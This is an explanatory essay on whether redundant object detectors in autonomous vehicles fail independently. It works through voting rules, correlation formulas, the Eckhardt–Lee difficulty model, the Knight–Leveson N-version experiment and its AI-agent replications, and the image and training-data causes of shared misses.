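# Detector diversity as a safety argument: do object detectors fail independently?

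## The safety argument for running several detectors at once

An object detector is a program that finds certain kinds of objects, such as pedestrians or vehicles, in data from a camera or another sensor. Driverless cars and trains depend on detectors to notice what lies in their path, but every detector sometimes fails. Engineers therefore often run two or more side by side, arguing that the combination is safer than any single detector because they are unlikely to miss the same object.

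Suppose two detectors process the same camera images, and each missed 4% of pedestrians in earlier tests. If their misses are independent, the second detector will also miss 4% of the pedestrians that the first one missed. Together they miss 0.16% of pedestrians, or 16 in 10,000, so adding a second detector no better than the first cuts misses by a factor of 25. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) do this calculation with the same figures for driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, though each of their two detectors has its own camera.

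### What a detector reports

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (a rectangle around the object in the image), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system throws away boxes whose confidence falls below some cut-off. To measure performance, testers compare the remaining boxes with the true positions of the objects, which human labellers or a simulator have marked beforehand. The two sets of boxes almost never coincide exactly, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

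IoU = (area where the two boxes overlap) / (total area the two boxes cover)

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use a common IoU threshold of 0.5. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap by 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is therefore 0.6, which counts as a match. If the detector's box is another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33 and the pedestrian counts as missed, although the detector's box still covers half of the true box.

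A miss, or false negative, is a real object with no matching box, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a box that matches no real object. The badly placed box above counts as one of each. Lowering the confidence cut-off generally removes some misses and adds false alarms, so a figure like 4% applies only to the cut-off, overlap threshold and test images used to measure it.

Some misses are harmless. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, an Intel paper on automated vehicles, argues that failing to recognise an object 50 metres off the side of the road should not count, since the car would have driven the same way if it had recognised the object. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) likewise concentrates on errors that make a dangerous situation look harmless, and calls the opposite error a "ghost". Below, a miss means a failure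 to detect an object that is present and relevant.

Weast regards false alarms mostly as a matter of comfort, because needless braking hurts nobody if the drivers behind keep their distance. That is a big assumption. The ISO 21448 standard covers road-vehicle hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that the standard's worked example for automatic emergency braking treats needless braking as the hazard, because it can cause a rear-end collision.

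### The argument in premises

Safety engineers use the word channel for one complete path from sensor to detection output, able to report an object on its own. Two channels may share the first stretch of that path, as when two detectors take their images from one camera. The argument for a pair of channels then runs:

1. Tests give the miss rate of each channel, p₁ and p₂.
2. The channels fail independently, so the probability that both miss the same object is p₁ × p₂.
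3. The system reports an object if at least one channel does, and so misses an object only when both channels miss it.
4. Therefore the system's miss rate is p₁ × p₂. With 4% each, that is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Ordinary testing is enough to establish the first premise when miss rates are a few per cent, and the third is a design decision. The second, independence, is disputed. Without it, the pair could miss anywhere from 0% of pedestrians, if the detectors never miss the same one, to 4%, if they always do. If the second detector misses a quarter of the pedestrians that the first one missed, the pair misses 1%, more than six times the figure predicted by assuming independence.

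Larger estimates of the safety gain depend on the same premise. Weast imagines two sensing channels, each only as good as a human driver, with a crash probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of driving. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Weast describes as 50,000 times better than a human, and that entire improvement comes from premise 2.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the same product for any number of neural networks, on the condition that their failures are independent. They then test this condition by measuring the correlation between failures. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, strongly recommend diversity but tell developers not to assume that failures are independent.

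### Any, majority or all

Premise 3 uses one of several possible voting rules. Under the "any" rule, the system reports an object when at least one channel does; under a majority rule, when more than half do; and under the "all" rule, when every channel does. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, express these rules as OR, M-of-N and AND.

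The rules trade misses against false alarms. Suppose three detectors watch one pedestrian crossing. Each overlooks a person there 4% of the time and reports a person at an empty crossing 4% of the time. If all these errors were independent, the rules would perform as follows:

| Rule | Detectors that must report | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | at least 1 of 3 | 0.0064% | 11.5% |
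| Majority | at least 2 of 3 | 0.47% | 0.47% |
| All | 3 of 3 | 11.5% | 0.0064% |

Which column matters more depends on what the machine does next. A freight train can stop, and Gleirscher and colleagues use the "any" rule within each pair of channels. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the "all" rule for a system that reads airport signs from an aircraft's forward camera. Two different neural networks process the video, and a monitor passes on the first network's answer only if the second reports the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. The designers set the IoU threshold for this match at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

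This arrangement protects against acting on a misread sign, but not against overlooking one. A miss by either network blocks the output, and if both miss the sign, the monitor has no disagreement to detect. Multiplying the miss rates would be wrong under the "all" rule, where two independent detectors that each miss 4% of signs together miss nearly 8%.

"Majority voting" is ambiguous in a safety argument with only two channels. A strict majority requires both detectors to report an object, which tends to increase misses. The "consensus" rule that Nagao and Machida test accepts an object when at least half of the detectors report it, which for a pair is the same as "any" and tends to reduce misses.

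### Better accuracy without fewer shared misses

Much of the work on combining detectors aims for higher scores, not to support safety claims. It produces ensembles, in which the designer merges the outputs of several models into one. *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev and Wang, 2019) uses confidence scores to average the boxes that different detectors propose, and it reached top results in benchmark competitions. Averaging helps because the errors partly cancel when one detector puts its box a little too far left and another a little too far right. Majority voting helps by removing false alarms that only one detector raises.

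Averaging and voting both work on boxes that already exist, so neither can help if no detector has put a box around the pedestrian. Nagao and Machida formalize this as an upper limit on reliability: no voting strategy can correct an error that all the detectors share.

Averaging can also lose an object that one detector found. If one detector of three reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.9 and the other two report nothing, counting the missing detections as zeros gives the pedestrian a score of 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.5 then removes the box. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) compares four ways of scoring merged boxes, some of which penalise missing detections in this way. Taking the highest individual score, which is similar to the "any" rule, gave the best results.

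Nagao and Machida's own experiment shows that, at least in a driving simulator, adding a detector can lower accuracy while slightly reducing shared errors. They ran up to five detection models on the same simulated images and scored the combinations by mean average precision (mAP), a standard benchmark measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Four models under the consensus rule scored 0.609, not far above the 0.588 of the best single model. Adding a fifth, weaker model lowered the score under the "any" rule from 0.588 to 0.563, but it raised their measure of coverage, which drops only when every model makes the same error, from 0.950 to 0.956.

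The same detectors can serve as an ensemble or as redundant channels. A benchmark score can justify the ensemble, but a claim that redundant channels make a vehicle safe requires knowing how often the detectors miss the same object, which a benchmark score does not measure.

### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same task, and the channels may be identical. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of fire protection, where identical systems in different places are useful because one fire is unlikely to reach them all. Diversity means the channels differ in a way that should prevent one cause from making them all fail.

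Running identical copies of a detector protects against only some faults. *SafeDSE* (2026), which catalogues safety architectures, pairs replication with random hardware faults and diverse redundancy with systematic faults, which are built into the design. A system that runs two copies of one neural network on separate computers still works if one processor burns out. But if one copy misses a pedestrian because of its training, the other will miss the same pedestrian when given the same image.

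Detectors can differ in two main ways. Algorithm diversity means processing the same sensor data with different models or methods. Sensor diversity means using sensors that work on different physical principles, such as cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) sets out a pedestrian-detection scheme for orchard machines that combines both, with several types of sensor and more than one algorithm for each sensor. It also includes different types of processor and suggests different software frameworks for different neural networks.

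Cameras, lidar and radar provide overlapping but unequal information, so the number of sensors is a poor measure of a vehicle's redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. Redundancy also depends on how the designer connects the sensors. In what Weast describes as the traditional approach, camera, radar and lidar data all go into a single model of the surroundings. This forms one channel, which may be unable to cope with mud on the camera lens. Weast's alternative has separate camera and radar-lidar channels, each good enough to drive the car alone.

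Even thorough diversity in design does not guarantee that failures are statistically independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, warns against confusing the two and argues that the benefit of diversity has to be established for each relevant failure mechanism, which a difference in technology alone does not do.

### Who makes the argument, and why

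The car industry is the most open about multiplying failure probabilities. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, splits its perception system into a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem. It states that the probability of the whole system missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. Within each subsystem, Mobileye also uses different algorithms, for example detecting vehicles both by pattern recognition in one camera's image and by triangulation between several cameras.

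The motive for running several detectors is largely to reduce the testing needed to show that the system is safe. Serious accidents are so rare that showing a single channel to be safe enough takes an enormous amount of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* estimates more than a billion hours if one makes no further assumptions, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If two channels fail independently, each can fail once in 10,000 cases and both will fail together only once in 100 million. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page therefore advertises tens of thousands of hours of validation data in place of hundreds of millions. ISO 21448 also allows this kind of reduction, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that either the channels must share no failure modes or the statistical model must account for the dependence.

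Railway engineers face the same difficulty, though their target is different. Gleirscher and colleagues use a limit of one dangerous failure per ten million hours and conclude from published error rates that a single channel based on machine learning cannot meet it.

In aviation, Dmitriev and colleagues use diversity without multiplying failure probabilities. Certification rules grade airborne systems by the harm a failure could do, and they argue that two dissimilar networks, each developed to level D, can together satisfy the stricter level C. Five of the certification objectives they analyse rest on this design. One of these requires a measure of how completely the tests cover the detailed requirements, and they know of no suitable measure for a neural network. The second network therefore replaces evidence they cannot produce, so it is important to know how differently the two networks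 fail.

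## What independent failure means and why separately built systems fall short of it

Two detectors fail independently if knowing that one has missed an object doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it too. If their miss probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss the object is then p₁ × p₂.

A trained detector normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so the element of chance in its failures comes from which images it receives. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this point about ordinary software in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault, but nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. Independence, like a miss rate, therefore depends on the stream of images. Two detectors might fail independently on clear motorways but together on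 wet city streets.

### What a small correlation does to the product

The error correlation ρ measures how far two channels depart from independence. It is the Pearson correlation between their failure indicators, which equal 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. An indicator with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so rearranging the definition of ρ gives an exact formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

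If two detectors each miss 4% of pedestrians, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.0016 + 0.0384ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of about 0.22, which many fields would call weak, raises that probability from 0.16% to 1%.

When both channels have the same miss rate p, the shared-miss rate is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p times the product, or roughly 1 + ρ/p for small p. The correlation term overtakes the product once ρ exceeds about p, so the better the channels are, the less correlation it takes to spoil the calculation:

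| Failure rate of each channel | Shared failures as a multiple of the product, ρ = 0.01 | Same, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 501 | 5,001 |

With a correlation of 0.01, Mobileye's two channels, each failing once in 10,000 cases, would fail together about once in a million cases instead of once in 100 million. At the same correlation, Weast's hypothetical pair of channels, each with a crash probability of 1 in 50,000 per hour, would be 100 times better than a human driver instead of 50,000 times better. To justify the original figures, an engineer would have to show that the correlation is practically zero. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability.

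If the dependence is unknown, the shared-miss rate can be as high as the smaller of p₁ and p₂, but no higher, because every shared miss is also a miss by the better channel. The separate miss rates alone therefore guarantee only that the pair, under the "any" rule, misses no more often than its better channel.

This limit also affects how to read a correlation. If one detector misses 1% of objects and the other misses 4%, ρ cannot exceed 0.49. At that value the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses and contributes nothing, although a reader could take 0.49 to mean partial overlap. When misses are rare, ρ also cannot fall far below zero. Two detectors that each miss 4% of objects and never miss the same one have a correlation of only −0.04.

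With three channels, pairwise correlations are not enough to establish independence. Three detectors that each miss 4% of objects can be uncorrelated in every pair and still all miss the same object 0.16% of the time, compared with 0.0064% under full independence. This happens if any object missed by two of them is also missed by the third.

### Separate teams and separate hardware

Littlewood and colleagues complain that writers on diversity use "independent" too freely. It can mean that two teams worked without contact, that two channels run on separate equipment, or that failures are statistically independent. Only statistical independence justifies multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. Littlewood and colleagues describe how different ways of working lead to different products, which with luck fail differently. The safety argument needs evidence about those failures, not just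 about how the teams worked.

The idea that redundancy multiplies reliability comes from hardware that wears out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, accepts that wear-out failures are independent but notes that failures caused by software design faults are not necessarily so. Hardware failures can also be dependent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, traces such dependence to operating conditions. If components are more likely to fail in some environments than in others, a redundant system will be less reliable than independence predicts.

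Separate computers sometimes help against software faults, even when they run identical programs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem fault-tolerant computers, where a second copy of the software survived 82% of software-caused failures. The two machines were only loosely synchronised, so a rare internal state that made one copy fail often did not occur in the other. They also cite an experiment that gave a failed program a slightly altered input, where the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault. Two copies of a detector that process exactly the same image get no such benefit.

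### Why varying difficulty makes systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show why systems built by two teams with no contact should still be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They consider the population of programs that programmers might write for one specification. For detectors, the population could be every network that a given training procedure might produce.

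The central quantity in the model is the probability that a system picked at random from the population fails on input x, which later authors call the difficulty function, θ(x). If 31% of the possible detectors would miss the pedestrian in a certain image taken at dusk, θ is 0.31 for that image.

Now pick two systems separately and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), whichever system the other pick produced, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. Since the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean,

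P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single system, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two systems would fail together if they were independent, and the variance is the excess over that rate. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

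For a worked example, take two separately trained detectors and a mixture of easy and hard images:

| Images | Share of all images | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 31% | 9.61% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 0.97% |

Each detector misses 4% of pedestrians, so if they failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.16% of the time. The shared-miss rate is 0.97%, six times that, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.21. The detectors don't influence each other, but their misses are correlated because more than three quarters of the first detector's misses fall on hard images, where the second detector misses 31% of pedestrians, compared with 4% overall.

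Within each group of images, the detectors fail independently, so both miss 0.01% of the easy images (1% of 1%) and 9.61% of the hard ones (31% of 31%). Statisticians call this independence given the input. Multiplying the overall miss rates requires independence over all the inputs that the vehicle meets, which fails because those inputs mix easy and hard images. Proof that two teams never communicated supports independence given the input, which Eckhardt and Lee already assume, but not independence over all inputs.

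Their own illustration uses two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the tails probability across conditions, and it is close to the 0.0081 in the detector example. It makes little difference to the coins' product of 0.25, but the detectors' product is only 0.0016, so their variance is about five times as large as the product.

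The effect also occurs when each input causes only a small share of programs to fail. For lack of data, Eckhardt and Lee made up a population in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, every program is correct on almost 99% of inputs, and the average failure rate is 1 in 5,000. Two programs from this population would fail together about 150 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority-voting system would need seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

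Adding detectors therefore reduces shared misses less than multiplying their miss rates would predict. In the example with easy and hard images, a third detector under the "any" rule lowers the shared-miss rate from 0.97% to 0.30%, while independence predicts 0.0064%. Almost all the remaining misses are on hard images, where each extra detector still misses 31%. Under majority voting, adding detectors also makes failure more likely on an input that more than half of the detector population gets wrong.

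The theorem is about the average over many possible pairs of programs. Eckhardt and Lee stress that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, so the theorem cannot prove that a given pair of detectors is dependent. But it does remove the usual reason for assuming that they are independent, so the engineer needs evidence about that pair.

### Different methods can do better

Eckhardt and Lee draw both systems from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to systems built by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the same reasoning gives

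P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two fail together less often than the product of their failure rates.

Suppose that each method again misses 1% of pedestrians in easy images and 31% in hard ones, but that the hard 10% are different images for each. On 80% of images both methods miss 1%, and on the other 20% one misses 31% and the other 1%. The shared-miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0031 = 0.0007, or 0.07%, less than half the product. Everything depends on how much the two hard sets overlap:

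| Share of A's hard images that are also hard for B | Both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.52% |
| All | 0.97% |

The second row shows independence, where the overlap is what chance alone would produce. If half of the hard images are hard for both methods, shared misses are already more than three times as frequent as they would be under independence.

Even when the overlap is unknown, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because θ_A θ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². If the two kinds of same-method pair are equally good, a mixed pair is on average at least as good. If A is much better than B, two systems of type A may still beat one of each. This does not guarantee a negative covariance. To expect one, the designer needs a reason to think that different inputs are hard for the two methods,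 or measurements showing that they are.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether failures are statistically independent in N-version programming, in which programmers separately write several programs to one specification and the system takes the majority output. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all to the same specification for an anti-missile system. Given simulated radar reflections, each program had to evaluate fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

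The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment, so that a common set would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from the result of a trusted reference program. The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

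If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would give the probability that none fails on a given input and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail together. Over a million inputs, this predicts about 126 coincident failures, but the programs produced 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed together.

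Dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Their correlation was 0.59, the highest their failure rates allow. Program 6, from Virginia, and program 22, from Irvine, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected under independence. An engineer who knew only that failures were dependent across the population could not have known which kind of pair a particular system contained.

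Some of the shared failures came from similar mistakes, but counting shared mistakes is a poor way to estimate how often programs fail together. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, but forgot one of the two possible cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. That mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

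### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped found the approach, and several former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded around 1990. The main criticism was that the students who wrote the programs had worked without a disciplined development process, on a small problem and with too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. A UCLA study with six programs found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

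Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, faults that looked unrelated had sometimes caused failures on the same input. They also pointed to the NASA-led study, which used 20 programs from four universities and a method closer to the UCLA team's, and which also rejected independence.

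The critics were right that the development process matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk as evidence that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce coincident failures. But programs can fail together less often and still not fail independently. If a better process also makes each program more reliable, the product of their failure probabilities shrinks too, and a smaller correlation is enough to push the rate of coincident failure above it.

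Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. The objection is even weaker for missed objects, because two detectors that both miss a pedestrian do not disagree.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and did not say that running several versions is useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for voting groups of three, which is roughly 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been only about 0.000001. "N-Version Design Versus One Good Version", a 1997 article by Les Hatton, argues that several dependent versions can still be a worthwhile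 alternative to one good one, which is compatible with Knight and Leveson's result. A pair of detectors can be well worth having even when multiplying their miss rates gives a badly wrong estimate of how often both miss.

### Programs written by AI

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help, have made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

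Using different programming languages did little to make programs fail independently. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation only for pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. There were 146 such pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

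Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one exceptionally bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is good at suppressing an outlier like that. Voting does not help when two of the three programs share the circle mistake. Nearly a third of all possible groups still failed at least once.

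Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures were scattered at random over the tests. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Since the comparison treats all tests as equally hard, some of the excess is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

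Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even the most reliable combination of two models, at 0.97, did not beat the best single model, at 0.98. Failures that looked different could also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same underlying mistake.

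Almeida and colleagues come closest to the case of two detectors under the "any" rule, because they count a pair as failing only when both programs fail. They collected old human-written solutions to three contest problems, from before language models were in common use, and had 14 language models write thousands more. They then measured how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program, comparing groups with the same average failure rate. Two of the problems gave these improvements:

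| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

For some groups of programs, mixed pairs failed together less often than independence would predict, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. The largest ratio, over 2.9 million, came from pairing human-written programs with programs written by smaller, openly available models. Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive, because almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. The programs are also short solutions to contest problems, and when failure rates are very low, a single remaining fault can largely determine the figures.

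The study also measured difficulty by calculating how many programs of each kind failed each test. On 3n+1, about 43% of human programs failed on a group of 3,725 tests out of 5,000, while only about 2.5% of programs from commercial AI models failed on the same tests. The two methods therefore had different difficulty functions on this problem. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, improved pairs of AI programs on two of the three problems but did not change the benefit of pairing an AI program with a human one.

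## Causes of failure that detectors share when they receive the same image

Two detectors can have very different architectures, meaning the steps and layers that turn an image into boxes, and still have a lot in common. If they run on one camera, they receive the same pixels. Their developers have often trained them on the same labelled photographs to find the same list of objects, and the same software may process their output. Each of these can be a common cause, a single condition that makes both detectors miss the same pedestrian. The table follows an object from the scene to the system's output:

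| Stage | What the detectors may share | Does a different architecture help? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Darkness, glare, fog, dirt, hidden or distant objects, camera faults | Only if enough information remains |
| Training | Datasets, pretrained networks, rare objects, labelling mistakes | A little |
| Task definition | List of classes, size cut-offs, matching rules | No |
| Detection | Ways of proposing and classifying regions | Yes, for some misses |
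| Removal of duplicates | Suppression of overlapping boxes | Yes, if the new design does without it |
| Later processing | Tracker, voter, computer, clock | No |

### The image

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) groups camera faults by where they occur: the lens, the camera body, the colour filter in front of the sensor, the sensor itself, and the processor that turns raw readings into a picture. In simulations of these faults, condensation and ice severely affected every detector, while most detectors tolerated most scratches and dirt. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults including parallel lines that a faulty sensor adds across the picture, and pixels permanently damaged by intense light, for instance from a lidar.

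Images from a working camera also vary widely in difficulty. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on pedestrian detectors, but it also reports how often pedestrians were missed without an attack. In its simulated scenes, the miss rate was 6% on a sunny day, 7% in hard rain, 14% in rain with fog, 26% in fog and 31% on a clear night. Suppose two detectors both had these miss rates, met the five conditions equally often and failed independently within each condition. They would both miss the same pedestrian 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if they had the same average miss rate and failed independently overall. This increase comes from weather and light alone and doesn't include the effect of differences between images taken in the same conditions.

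### What no algorithm can recover

A better detector may still find a pedestrian in some degraded images, but others no longer contain the necessary information. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) studies images taken in very dim light, where random variation in the few photons detected can make a sneaker look like a sandal. Later digital processing cannot restore information that the sensor failed to capture.

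The extreme case is a pedestrian in fog so thick that the image is identical, pixel for pixel, to one of an empty road. Any detector, whatever its design, must give the same output for both scenes, so it either misses the pedestrian or raises a false alarm on the empty road.

Usually the fog is thinner, and the pedestrian changes the image slightly, but random noise could have produced much the same image without a pedestrian. The best any method can do then is to compare two probabilities:

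Λ(image) = P(image | pedestrian present) / P(image | no pedestrian)

and report a pedestrian when Λ exceeds some threshold. Statisticians call this method the ideal observer. *Using gradient of Lagrangian function to compute efficient channels* (2025), a paper on assessing image quality, describes it as the upper limit on performance in this kind of task. At a given false-alarm rate, no other way of processing the image misses fewer pedestrians.

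The limit also applies to groups of detectors. Two detectors combined under the "any" rule take in one image and give one answer, so mathematically they are a single detector. Their shared-miss rate therefore cannot fall below the ideal observer's miss rate at the same false-alarm rate. Without more information, the only way to lower this minimum is to accept more false alarms, up to the useless extreme of a system that never misses a pedestrian because it always reports one.

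To see how much a floor matters, suppose each detector misses 4% of pedestrians, and that a fraction f of all pedestrians leave no usable trace in the image. Suppose also that the detectors fail independently on the rest. Then n detectors all miss the same pedestrian with probability

f + (1 − f) × ((0.04 − f) / (1 − f))ⁿ

| Pedestrians with no usable trace | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
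|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 0.0064% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| 2% | 2.04% | 2.00% |

Even if only one pedestrian in a thousand leaves no trace in the image, three detectors together miss about 17 times as many pedestrians as they would if they failed independently, and a hundred detectors would hardly do better than three.

Nobody can calculate the floor for real streets, because that would require knowing how probable every possible image is with and without a pedestrian. The floor applies only to the information the detectors receive. The next video frame may show the pedestrian clearly, and a different kind of sensor may pick up what the camera did not. Sometimes the detector itself discards information. If it shrinks an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide becomes 4 pixels wide. A second detector that works at full resolution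 can help, but one that shrinks the image equally loses the same detail.

Tests can easily understate the minimum rate at which detectors fail together, because human labellers often work from the same image. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) shows an example from KITTI, a well-known collection of street scenes, in which the labellers probably overlooked a person almost completely hidden by a car. If the labeller and both detectors overlook someone, the test records no miss.

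### The training data

When an image is ambiguous, a detector's output depends on what it learned from similar images. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, classifying land cover in an aerial image that records 204 bands of light. It compares ten methods, from classical statistics to recent neural networks. Every method misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in all five runs, each with a different random seed.

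Most of these errors confused two classes, which Faghih and colleagues attribute to similar spectra. In the run they examined most closely, among the pixels that every method misclassified, 14,842 errors mistook one of these classes for the other, and only 424 were the reverse. Similar spectra alone do not explain why all ten methods erred in the same direction. The reason may be that the methods were all trained on the same pixels.

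Object detectors often share training data at two stages. The first part of a detector, the backbone, extracts visual features such as edges and textures. In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues describe it as standard practice to start with a backbone already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers then train the whole detector on examples of the objects it must find, often from public datasets such as COCO, which covers 80 everyday classes.

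Detectors can miss objects that are rare in the training data, even when those objects are easy to see. In *Generalizable Blood Cell Detection via Unified Dataset and Faster R-CNN* (2025), the detector drew no box around a clearly visible basophil, a rare white blood cell. The paper attributes the miss mainly to the shortage of examples, along with visual complexity, and not to the architecture. Detectors can miss small objects for the same reason. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* finds that YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, which have different architectures, both rarely detect small pedestrians, and attributes this to how few appeared in the training data.

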